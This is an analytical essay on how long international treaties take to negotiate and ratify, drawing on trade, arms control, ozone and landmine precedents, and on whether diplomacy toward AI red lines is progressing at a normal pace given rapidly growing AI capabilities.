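Trade agreements are easier to study because governments sign so many of them. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, searched news archives for the dates of 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009. They found a mean of 28 months between the day governments announced that they would negotiate and the day they reached a deal.

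To see what lengthens the talks, they used a Cox model, a standard statistical method for studying how long things last. It estimates the hazard, which here means the rate at which unfinished talks reach a deal at a given moment:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The term h₀(t) is a baseline rate that can change over time. Each x is a feature of the talks, such as the number of countries, and its β measures how much that feature speeds up or slows down the talks. The β for the natural logarithm of the number of countries is −0.642, so doubling the number of countries multiplies the hazard by 2^−0.642, or about 0.64. Talks among eight countries therefore reach a deal at a rate about a third lower than talks among four. The rate falls by about half if the countries come from different regions. Richer countries and those that trade more finished sooner, while the participation of the United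 States or the European Union made no clear difference.

Moser and Rose set these results beside the worldwide trade rounds held under the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor:

| Round | Start and end | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | April to October 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | April to August 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | September 1950 to April 1951 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | January 1955 to May 1956 | 26 | 16 |
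| Dillon | September 1960 to July 1962 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | May 1964 to June 1967 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | September 1973 to November 1979 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | September 1986 to April 1994 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | November 2001, unfinished in 2012 | 153 | More than 123 |

The number of participants can't fully explain the trend. The Torquay round had 38 participants and took seven months, while the Dillon round had 26 and took 22 months. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* reports that trade agreements take longer to negotiate and ratify when they contain more provisions that go beyond WTO rules. It also reports that negotiations tend to be longer when governments face political constraints, as they often do in democracies.

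### A forecast for an AI agreement

Guest wanted to know how long the United States and China would need to agree on limits to dangerous AI training runs. He started from five reference classes and weighted each by how relevant he thought it was.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean, in years | Counted from | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks | Signature |
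| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks | Signature |
| Richer countries' safeguards agreements with the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal | Signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal | Signature |

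The weighted mean is (0.1 × 3.4) + (0.2 × 3.9) + (0.2 × 9.4) + (0.2 × 2.9) + (0.3 × 3.2), or about 4.5 years.

Guest describes this as the time from the start of formal negotiations to a signed agreement, but only the two classes of nuclear arms agreements fit that description. A count that starts at a written proposal can begin long before formal talks. The count for safeguards agreements, which let the IAEA inspect a country's civilian nuclear sites, includes any years in which a government had joined the treaty but done nothing about inspections, and it continues after the agreement is signed.

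The safeguards class supplies 1.9 of the 4.5 years, and the weighted mean of the other four classes is 3.3 years. It could reasonably be left out, since these were bilateral agreements that carried out a treaty states had already made. But it is also the most informative class about inspections. Richer countries took more than nine years on average to bring their agreements into force, despite the treaty's target of 18 months. If AI red lines needed a separate inspection agreement with each country, the average for the main treaty would badly understate the wait.

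Simonelli's data receives half of the total weight because one of the two multilateral classes is a subset of the other. Guest acknowledges that this overlap makes the spread of durations look narrower than it is.

His own forecast was about four years from when political elites and the public become alarmed, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years. He expected frightened leaders to move faster than the negotiators of past treaties, but thought they might also wait to learn which safety measures worked best.

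The forecast applies only if the two governments negotiate seriously and would eventually succeed. Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 per cent, assuming widespread alarm and a strong campaign for an agreement. He multiplied a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would settle on an approach to China by a 70 per cent chance that serious talks would follow. Summarizing his forecast as "an AI treaty takes four years" therefore leaves out the outcome he considered more likely, that serious talks never happen.

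The 60 and 70 per cent figures are informed guesses. Guest had searched hard for data on how often states conclude the agreements they propose, and was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published a good dataset.

### The talks that produced nothing

A dataset of this kind exists for trade, though it starts with negotiations rather than proposals. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, traced every attempt by the United States and Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. Because governments often drop talks without announcing it, the sources included press releases, archived government web pages and leaked diplomatic cables. Of 68 negotiations, 35 succeeded, 31 (46 per cent) failed and two were still going on.

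Many talks never formally end, so deciding when they have failed takes some judgement. Konken counted a negotiation as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no stated plan to meet in the next 12. Nearly all the successful talks had gaps of less than 18 months between rounds. One exception was Canada's negotiation with the European Free Trade Association, which stopped for six years over access to the Canadian shipbuilding market but still produced an agreement in 2007.

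The failed talks lasted 36.6 months on average, compared with 21.8 months for the rest. Studying only successful talks therefore creates a selection effect, since the signed agreements alone would suggest that the process takes less than two years. All 88 agreements that Moser and Rose studied were signed, and Simonelli also studied only completed agreements, so their means measure how long negotiations take when they succeed.

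An observer could not have identified the hopeless negotiations from their length alone. Canada and South Korea reached a deal after 103 months and 11 rounds. Canada and a group of four Central American countries gave up after 113 months and 12 rounds, and Canada then concentrated on a deal with Honduras alone.

The failed talks did differ from the rest in other ways. They had about ten parties on average, compared with three. Many also continued after the leader who started them had left office. For instance, Canada's prime minister Justin Trudeau halted two sets of talks after his predecessor's government had completed seven rounds with Japan and ten with India.

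Applying the 46 per cent figure directly to arms control or AI would be risky. Konken argues that leaders have become more willing to let trade talks fail because tariffs are already low. Governments might try harder to avoid failure when the subject is a shared danger, but rivals negotiating over weapons trust each other less than most trading partners do. The dataset also includes only talks that had at least one formal round. Konken concedes that the number of agreements officials merely suggest is unknowable. The failure rate among those must be higher.

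### Why governments hold out

States that all want a treaty can still spend years arguing about its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats cooperation as two problems: governments first bargain over the terms, then have to stop one another from cheating. Political scientists had argued that cheating is less tempting when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat has more to lose if the others retaliate. Fearon accepted this, but showed that the same expectation can slow the bargaining. If a clause will bind a country for decades, its government may accept another year of delay to get a better one, so each government waits for the others to give way.

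The trade rounds fit this account. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress expired. The deadlines that trade negotiators set for themselves had mostly been useless. In the Uruguay Round even the congressional deadlines failed, because the United States and the European Community were each waiting for the other to back down on farm subsidies. The missed deadlines in the plastics and pandemic talks seem less surprising given that the governments in both could give themselves more time.

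A government has a further reason to wait if it expects its position to improve. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military production forever, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that American leaders found the arms race costly but thought they could outlast the other side. The same reasoning could apply to AI. A government that expects to be further ahead in two years has an incentive to wait until then to negotiate, even if it eventually wants an agreement.

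One way to test the theory is to compare permanent agreements with temporary ones, where a bad clause matters less. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, did this with a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Some of the difference may come from the subjects, since governments are more likely to want permanent agreements on important issues, which they would bargain hard over anyway.

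Still, the result suggests that negotiators could save time by accepting an end date and trying to extend the agreement later, as happened with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. Bearce and colleagues point out that this makes the agreement less durable. For AI red lines, that could be a serious drawback, because a ban lasting only a few years might expire just as the prohibited systems became easy to build.

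### Delay under a consensus rule

The CCW talks on autonomous weapons showed how one state can use a consensus rule to block a mandate. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, offer a mathematical model of why such a rule can cause delay even if every participant would gain from an immediate agreement. Three or more players have to divide a fixed benefit, which loses value with each round they fail to agree. A round goes as follows:

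1. Each player can publicly promise to reject any offer below a chosen amount. A government might do this by announcing its demands at home, so that backing down would be embarrassing.
2. Chance decides which promises hold. Some players get an excuse to drop theirs, for example because new scientific evidence has appeared.
3. The model picks one player at random to propose a division of the benefit, and everyone votes. A player whose promise still holds must reject any offer below the promised amount.
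4. If the proposal gets enough votes, the game ends. Otherwise the players start again.

If everyone has to agree, players are tempted to demand a lot, promise not to back down, and hope the others will. Sometimes too many of these promises hold, the demands add up to more than there is to share, and the round fails. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium (a stable pattern of play) with harmful delay. An equilibrium without delay exists only if there are few players and the promises are very likely to hold. The problem gets worse as the number of players grows, and the delay does more harm when the gaps between sessions are long.

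The delay disappears under any other voting rule, even one that requires the consent of all players but one. A player who asks for too much can then be left out, so the players compete to be included.

This result probably overstates what majority voting could do for a treaty. In the model, a vote binds every player, but a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to join, as India did with the nuclear test ban. Majority voting therefore removes delay in adopting a text but does much less to bring in reluctant states. The model also does not cover whether the decision harms the outvoted players, and that possible harm is the main argument for unanimity.

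The gaps between sessions in the model are relevant to forums that meet infrequently. The CCW's expert group, for example, met for ten days in 2026. After a failed round, delegates to such a forum wait months to try again, whereas delegates who met continuously could do so the next morning.

### Ratification adds more time

Except for the safeguards class, the averages above cover only the time up to signature or an earlier stage. The nuclear, chemical, ozone and landmine treaties took between 1.3 and about 4.7 years to go from adoption to entry into force. Many states took longer to ratify.

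Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, studied how quickly states joined disarmament treaties from 1976 to 2020. States were slower to join treaties that bound them more strictly, but faster to join those that defined their duties more precisely or delegated more authority to outside bodies. States with rivals were also slower. Alliance membership seemed to speed up ratification, though the evidence was weak.

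AI red lines would be strict by definition, and the countries that matter most are rivals, so both findings suggest that ratification would be slow. The results on precision and delegation are more encouraging. They suggest that extra time spent on clear definitions and an inspection body might not be wasted, because governments could ratify the finished treaty sooner.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured the share of signatories that had not ratified, not how long ratification took. In their database, the share was 28 per cent for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty. It was slightly smaller for agreements with more verification mechanisms, which is broadly in line with the finding on delegation, but the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant.

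The database lists 33 of these states for the Arms Trade Treaty, but the UN's current records list only 25, so some have probably ratified since. But a long wait also gives voters time to replace the government that signed.

Trade agreements rarely fail at ratification. Konken found that when Canadian and American trade talks failed, they mostly did so during negotiations, and suggests that leaders abandon a deal early if they expect their legislature to reject it. Domestic opposition can therefore delay a treaty long before the legislature votes on it.

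### What three years without a treaty would mean

Combining the statistics above gives an estimate of how much three years without a treaty should lower expectations of reaching one. The inputs are illustrative. The 54 per cent chance of eventual success is the share of trade talks in Konken's data that had not failed, and the mean durations come from Guest's reference classes and their weighted average.

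Assume that the time successful talks need follows an exponential distribution. This means that in every year the same fraction of the remaining successes is completed. Let p be the initial chance of success, m the mean duration of successful talks, and t the number of years that have passed. The calculation has three steps:

1. The share of eventual successes still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/m). With a mean of 2.9 years and t = 3, that is e^(−3/2.9), or about 0.355.
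2. Out of 100 negotiations, 54 will eventually succeed and 46 will not. After three years, 54 × 0.355, or about 19, of the successes are still unfinished. None of the 46 failures has produced a treaty either.
3. The chance that a negotiation without a treaty will still succeed is therefore 19 ÷ (19 + 46), or about 29 per cent.

As a formula, the updated chance is p × e^(−t/m) ÷ (p × e^(−t/m) + 1 − p). Longer mean durations give higher results:

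| Mean duration of successful talks | Successes still unfinished after three years, out of 54 | Failures, out of 46 | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 years | 19 | 46 | 29% |
| 4.5 years | 28 | 46 | 38% |
| 9.4 years | 39 | 46 | 46% |

So three years without a treaty is fairly bad news if successful talks usually take about three years, and only slightly bad news if they take nine.

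The initial chance of success matters at least as much as the mean duration. Someone who put that chance at 20 per cent, because the great powers are so reluctant, would end up at about 11 per cent with a mean of 4.5 years. The exponential assumption is also crude, since negotiators rarely finish a treaty in the first few weeks. If durations cluster more closely around a mean of 4.5 or 9.4 years, fewer successes arrive in the first three years, so the lack of a treaty by then is weaker evidence of failure.

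The chance of success also depends on whether the talks are still going. The table treats all 46 failures as indistinguishable from slow successes, but some would have visibly collapsed by then. If failed talks last 36.6 months on average, as in the trade data, and their durations are also exponential, only about 17 of the 46 would still be going after three years. With a mean of 2.9 years for the successes, talks still going at that point would have a 53 per cent chance of success, almost the same as at the start.

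All of this applies only to negotiations that have begun. In the formula, t is the time since the first written proposal or the start of formal talks, depending on which mean is used. If neither has happened, t is zero, however many summits governments have held. The formula then gives the initial 54 per cent, but that figure is wrong here because it describes talks that had already held a formal round.

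The chance of a treaty on AI red lines is the chance that states start negotiating multiplied by the chance that those negotiations succeed. If these were 40 and 54 per cent, the chance of a treaty would be about 22 per cent. This example shows the method and isn't a forecast, because the 40 per cent comes from Guest, who assumed a level of alarm that may not exist yet and whose figure covered only talks that would eventually succeed.

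Years without negotiations are evidence about the first of these chances. Fearon explains that governments may not bargain seriously if they think nobody could enforce the result, so a sample of negotiations leaves out the cases where enforcement looked hopeless. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because Nikita Khrushchev was sure that inspectors would spy, and Dulles used arms control talks mainly to win over public opinion. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s, over a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. A count that started with those talks would miss the years when governments didn't negotiate seriously because they had no way to check compliance.

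## Whether AI diplomacy is on a normal schedule

The table compares the four treaties with four possible starting points for AI diplomacy under the same headings. The chemical treaty has two dates for a first proposal because Britain's 1933 plan failed and governments did not return to the subject until 1968. The treaty's first warning is the first large-scale use of gas, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) dates to 1915.

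| Case | First warning | First formal proposal | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Major powers outside or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1945 | October 1958 | November 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | France and China until 1992, India still |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915 | 1933, then 1968 | 1984 | September 1992 | April 1997 | Russia until November 1997, none now |
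| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | By October 1983 | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | China and India at first |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | October 1992 | October 1996 | June 1997 | September 1997 | March 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| AI from 2013 (autonomous weapons) | November 2013 | August 2018 | None | – | – | United States and Russia |
| AI from 2019 (Council of Europe) | Before 2019 | September 2019 | By April 2022 | May 2024 | Needs five ratifications | China never signed |
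| AI from 2023 (Bletchley) | November 2023 | Arguably late 2026 | None | – | – | United States |
| AI from 2025 (Global Call) | September 2025 | Arguably late 2026 | None | – | – | United States |

Simonelli's averages start from a formal proposal. EU ministers recently proposed a global agreement on controlling AI, and if their appeal counts as a formal proposal, AI diplomacy has only just reached that starting point. The appeal may not count, because the ministers offered no text and named no prohibition, in which case AI diplomacy hasn't reached it yet.

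### Which starting points make AI look late

AI diplomacy has gone 3.1 years since the Bletchley summit without a negotiating mandate. That wait looks ordinary, because the landmine treaty took 4.7 years from first warning to mandate, the ozone treaty 10.8 and the nuclear treaty 20.3. If the count starts at the Global Call instead, the wait is little more than a year, which is too short to draw a conclusion from.

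The autonomous weapons talks look ordinary if counted from 2013, but late if counted from the formal proposal in 2018. Moving from proposal to mandate took a year and a half for ozone and eight months for landmines. Only the chemical talks took longer than the eight years that have already passed since the 2018 proposal.

Counting from 2019, the Council of Europe took 4.7 years to go from a feasibility study to an adopted treaty, which is quick. But the treaty is a framework convention, and *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes such conventions as setting up a two-step process. For ozone, the second step was the Montreal Protocol, which followed the Vienna Convention after 2.5 years. The same interval after the AI treaty's adoption in May 2024 ended in November 2026, and governments have not begun to negotiate a protocol listing prohibited systems. The Carnegie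 Endowment (2024) also worried that the convention's vague language about states' obligations would make it hard to enforce. If so, it may be a poor foundation for a protocol.

### Three years after a comparable start

Governments first discussed the danger from advanced AI together at the Bletchley summit. The older cases had no such summit, so the next table instead counts from the event that first brought each problem to the attention of governments or the public.

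| Case | Start | Three years later | From then to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ireland's draft resolution, October 1958 | UN about to call for a treaty | 6.7 years |
| Chemical | Geneva agenda, 1968 | Decision to deal with biological weapons first | About 21 years |
| Ozone | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | Plan of action for research | 10.2 years |
| Landmines | Founding of the campaign, October 1992 | Review conference heading for a weak result | 1.9 years |
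| AI | Bletchley, November 2023 | Summits, a UN dialogue, a US–China incident channel | Unknown |

None of the four cases had a negotiating mandate at this stage. The landmine case probably looked the least promising, yet it was about to move the fastest. On this evidence, AI diplomacy is not late.

AI diplomacy does lag in another way: governments have not said what they want to restrict in advanced AI, because the later summits dropped the plan made in Seoul. In most of these treaty cases, governments had named what they wanted to restrict by about the third year, such as biological weapons or anti-personnel mines. Ozone was slower, but by 1980 governments had named two chemicals to cut.

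The closest comparison in time is nuclear diplomacy, where the General Assembly called for a treaty three years and seven weeks after Ireland's first draft. In the Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*, a junior member of the Irish delegation who watched the vote describes it as "only a first step towards an actual treaty". Counted from the Bletchley summit, the same interval ends on 19 December 2026, and no resolution calling for AI red lines is in sight.

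### What a long average can excuse

The first premise of the argument for patience is that binding prohibitions have usually taken longer than three years. This is true of all four treaties if we count from the first warning, but only of the chemical treaty if we count from the mandate. The second premise, that diplomacy on advanced AI began in November 2023, also uses an early starting point. Since both premises count from an early start, the comparison is consistent, and the absence of a treaty is, by itself, little evidence of failure.

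But that conclusion is a weaker excuse for slow progress than it seems. Counting from an early date includes years of deadlock, which ended when a government changed course, as the United States did over its multilateral fleet and the Soviet Union over inspections, and not simply because enough time had passed. A long average reflects how long such changes took, but it is no reason to think that Washington and Beijing will change their positions on a similar timetable.

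So a long average can't excuse a process that has no mandate, though it does show that one may recover. Some of the time before a mandate can also be useful. NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history from India's chemical weapons authority, says the working group on chemical weapons at first had only to "define, through substantive examination, issues to be dealt with in the negotiations". Governments gave its successor a negotiating mandate in 1984. The experts on autonomous weapons have had a comparable task since 2023, but the UN's Global Dialogue on AI lacks even that.

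Another problem with the claim that AI diplomacy is moving at a normal pace is that almost no evidence could refute it. If 20.3 years from first warning to mandate is normal, as in the nuclear case, then AI diplomacy counted from Bletchley could go without a mandate until early 2044 and still be on schedule. A treaty in 2030 and another seventeen years of summits would fit the claim equally well. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris, What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* notes that the annual UN climate conferences took 21 years to produce the Paris Agreement, whose central provisions on cutting emissions are not binding. A comparison with the slowest treaties would not have shown that something was wrong at any point in those years.

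The explanation is testable only if it includes a prediction with a date, such as "By the end of 2027, governments will name the systems they want to prohibit." The claim that most prohibitions take a long time is too vague to test.

### Four successes and one untested case

Campaigners tend to cite past treaties as proof that rivals can cooperate. In *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, a discussion on LessWrong, a reader quotes the organisers' statement that two Cold War treaties prove "that cooperation is possible despite mutual distrust and hostility". The reader objects that one of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no verification. This is a good objection. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme.

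Even four treaties that worked well would show only that agreement is possible, because lists of precedents tend to leave out failures. They rarely include START II, for example, a treaty to cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The two governments agreed on it but never brought it into force, as Wasil and colleagues also note.

Conditions may also be worse now. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, describes arms control as at a low point. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. An average negotiating time from the 1960s or 1990s could therefore be too optimistic. But the nuclear negotiators finished their treaty during the Vietnam War, so bad relations don't rule out an agreement.

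Selection may also bias the record in the opposite direction. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people underestimate how often states and companies have held back from promising technologies, because a technology that nobody deployed leaves few traces. This is a reason for some optimism about restraint, but it is less relevant to how long treaties take, since governments and companies can hold back without a treaty.

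Dasdan asks more directly whether AI resembles the older cases, comparing it with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions. He judges AI to be the harder problem on most of them. AI has great economic as well as military value, while the weapons' value was mainly military. The same models and chips serve civilian and military purposes, software is hard to inspect, and leading the field brings prestige, whereas poison gas was seen as disgraceful. These are one author's qualitative judgements in a preliminary paper, and he grants that large training runs depend on specialised chips and data centres that outsiders can partly observe. He seems right about economic value, though, which weakens the comparison with landmines most, because few governments thought their prosperity depended on mines.

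The four treaties therefore give a rough idea of how long successful negotiations take. AI diplomacy is untested and the incentives to refuse an agreement are stronger, so these times are probably closer to a lower bound than to a forecast.

### What the fast cases shared

The nuclear, ozone and landmine treaties each took less than three years once governments had agreed to negotiate. The negotiators had earlier work to build on, and they either needed only a few governments to agree or were willing to leave some out. Each treaty had a narrow aim, and the ozone and landmine negotiations also had a target date.

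AI diplomacy has a good deal of groundwork, but most of it is in written proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023, which range from a framework convention to a multinational consortium for building advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a complete draft. Governments wrote the early ozone drafts, but no government has put forward one of these AI texts as its own. There is less official groundwork. Before the first UN Dialogue, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from NYU CIC, a research centre at New York University, suggested that the Dialogue should produce a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Negotiators could have used that framework to define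 red lines, but the Dialogue does not negotiate texts.

Only a few parties are decisive, which should help, but the difficulty is that they include the United States and China. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on safeguards against losing control of AI, but needs both countries on board. In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, Guest considered several ways to bring the two together. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that the most workable is for the United States and its allies to agree informally on a common position and then make a treaty with China, and a 30 per cent chance that it is a purely bilateral deal.

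Others would start without the reluctant powers. Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, suggest that a core group could adopt a first protocol, which should eventually apply to everyone. After the November talks on autonomous weapons, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for campaigners to take the issue to another forum. This approach could work for weapons roughly as it did for landmines, with the same gaps. It could also work for some red lines on how people use AI, such as a ban on undisclosed impersonation, which a government can enforce at home. It would do little about dangerous models, since American and Chinese companies build most of the advanced ones. The nuclear treaty could go ahead without France and China because the two largest nuclear powers had joined.

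People who want AI red lines disagree about how precisely they have defined what to prohibit. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that supporters of a ban on unsafe superintelligence agree on what to stop and only have to settle how. That is true of those supporters, but governments have not adopted their goal. The French Center for AI Safety, which helped organise the Global Call, still lists the choice of red lines as a research question in its agenda, *AI Red Lines*. The agenda also warns that some red lines could do more harm than good. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019, and the agenda says that banning the next generation of models would, in hindsight, probably have been a mistake. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would be narrow enough for a treaty, and the American and Chinese governments have already endorsed the principle.

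The agenda also calls time pressure a common element of fast agreements, and describes going "from credible threat to global treaty in under 2.5 years". The ozone treaty was that fast only if the count starts with the ozone hole. For AI, the Global Call set a target date that is about to pass, and Guterres asked for a framework within a year, but the people who set these dates don't control any negotiations. Canada's date worked because its government was hosting the signing and would go ahead with whoever came. *AI Red Lines* asks which country could champion an agreement now, and so far no country has offered to do what Canada did.

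### Telling slow progress from failure

The chemical weapons talks give a good reason for patience. An observer in 1971 could have said, correctly, that the talks had achieved nothing except a decision to discuss something else, that the superpowers disagreed about inspections, and that more meetings would not help. The treaty still came. Governments can also change their minds quickly, as Trump's shift on AI risks in autumn 2026 suggests, and negotiators can make use of the change if a forum already exists.

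A critic can reply that the chemical treaty came after 24 years because the Soviet Union changed course, and that talks on banning fissile material have produced no treaty after 31 years because no similar change has occurred. Leicht gives the example of the naval arms race, which continued for four years after the First World War although stopping it was plainly in everyone's interest. The race paused with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. In 1921, "these things take time" would have been a poor explanation for the lack of a treaty, even though one was a year away.

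The critic has the better account of why there is no AI agreement, but this does not establish that there never will be one. Both sides would have to revise their views in the light of the following developments:

- **The wording of successive decisions.** In slow but healthy talks, each decision commits governments to a little more, as when the chemical group went from defining issues to negotiating. AI has mostly gone the other way since Seoul. If Guterres's deadline passes in November 2027 and the General Assembly has still not named anything it wants to prohibit, AI will have fallen about a year behind the nuclear case, and normal pace will be a much weaker explanation.
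- **A written proposal from a state.** A government that submitted a list of red lines, even one that others rejected, would give AI diplomacy its equivalent of Ireland's draft. Appeals for "safeguards" do not, however many leaders sign them.
- **A concession by a decisive power.** The clearest sign of progress would be for Washington or Beijing to give up something it values, for example by letting foreign experts test a model before release. Bessent expects the two countries to share testing methods, which would be a small step towards this. A joint text that committed both to human control of nuclear launches would be a larger one if it were binding.
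- **The response to a serious accident.** Wilkinson and colleagues think that a crisis would weaken vetoes, though they accept that past crises have not reliably produced good rules. If AI caused a disaster across several countries and no negotiations opened in the following year or two, the case for patience would be in trouble, and so would the theory that governments are only waiting for a shock.
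- **What happens after a mandate.** If governments do agree to negotiate, they should have a working committee within months, unlike the governments that wanted a fissile material treaty.

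## What a fast-moving technology does to a normal schedule

Mustard gas was much the same in 1992 as in 1917, so negotiators could spend 24 years on a chemical weapons treaty without it becoming outdated. AI could change a great deal in two or three years. A treaty negotiated on a normal schedule might therefore describe systems that nobody builds any more, or ban ones that millions of people already use.

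*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) attributes the pacing problem, in which law falls behind technology, to technology speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower to react. Rules therefore often describe "a snapshot of a technology" that has since changed. In 1990, for example, the US Congress gave states a scale of duties for reducing ground-level ozone and tied it to the air-quality standard of the day. The same law required regulators to review that standard every five years. When they changed it in 1997, the scale no longer made sense.

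Treaties are harder to correct than national laws because no world legislature can amend them, and a change usually binds only the states that ratify it.

### Being too slow and knowing too little

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

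A government can face Collingridge's dilemma without having a pacing problem, although a blog post, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), calls the dilemma simply a restatement of the pacing problem. A government that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but in a technology's early years it still wouldn't know what to forbid. CFCs, for example, hardly changed between the 1930s and 1974, so the law had plenty of time to catch up with them. But by the time anyone suspected the harm, refrigeration and foam-making depended on them.

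AI has both problems, and each makes the other worse. When a technology changes quickly, there may be little time between the first good evidence of a danger and the point when too many people depend on the technology to give it up.

Collingridge recommended keeping options open, partly by preferring many small units of production to a few very large ones that need specialised infrastructure. A few companies train the most advanced AI in enormous data centres, which goes against that advice. Their investment makes them harder for a treaty to stop, but a few enormous buildings are easier to inspect than thousands of small ones.

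### How fast AI is changing

METR, an American research organisation, measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. The tasks are mostly in software and research.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released days after the Bletchley summit had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two years later, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. The longest horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. It doubled every 131 days when counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days when counting only those since 2024.

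These figures date from January 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even people who work on the measurements have underestimated the pace of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written early in 2026, a METR employee says that forecasts from only a month before already felt much too conservative.

The measurements are imprecise, though. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. They also depend heavily on the kind of work. In a separate note, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen, and that one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The fast doubling is therefore most relevant to red lines on cyberattacks and automated AI research, because both are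 largely software work.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, which also shows fast progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. That November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend.

AI is also doing more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. If that share keeps growing, the doubling time could shorten, and calculations that assume a constant doubling time would underestimate how fast AI improves.

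### Fifty-four months of doublings

In Guest's reference classes, talks that ended in an agreement lasted a mean of about 4.5 years, or 54 months. A capability that doubles every d months would double 54 ÷ d times in that period, growing by a factor of 2^(54/d).

A capability that doubles every seven months doubles about 7.7 times in 54 months and grows about 210-fold. If it doubles every four months, it doubles 13.5 times and grows about 11,600-fold. The table also shows METR's three estimates, the longest of which METR rounds up to seven months. The last column starts from a time horizon of 320 minutes and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year.

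| Doubling time | Doublings in 54 months | Growth | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7.7 | 210 times | About half a working year |
| 196 days | 8.4 | 330 times | 0.9 working years |
| 131 days | 12.5 | 6,000 times | 16 working years |
| 4 months | 13.5 | 11,600 times | 31 working years |
| 89 days | 18.5 | 360,000 times | 970 working years |

None of these is a forecast. The last row is almost certainly meaningless, because nobody could test a model on a task that would take a person a thousand years. But the table shows how little a negotiator can know in advance. Doubling times of seven and four months both fit the recent evidence reasonably well, yet their projections differ by a factor of 55 after 54 months.

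### What happens to a limit written at the start

Suppose negotiators had begun when the longest time horizon was 320 minutes and agreed in the first month to ban any model that could do a full eight-hour day's work. On the slower trend, models would have passed the limit after about four months. By the time the treaty was signed, the ban would have covered products that companies had been selling for four years. The negotiators would have had to agree to take these models away from their users, which is much harder than agreeing to prevent them in the first place.

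Negotiators could instead set the limit at the level they expect AI to reach by the end of the talks. If they assumed a doubling every seven months but it actually took four, models would reach the limit after 31 months, nearly two years before the talks ended.

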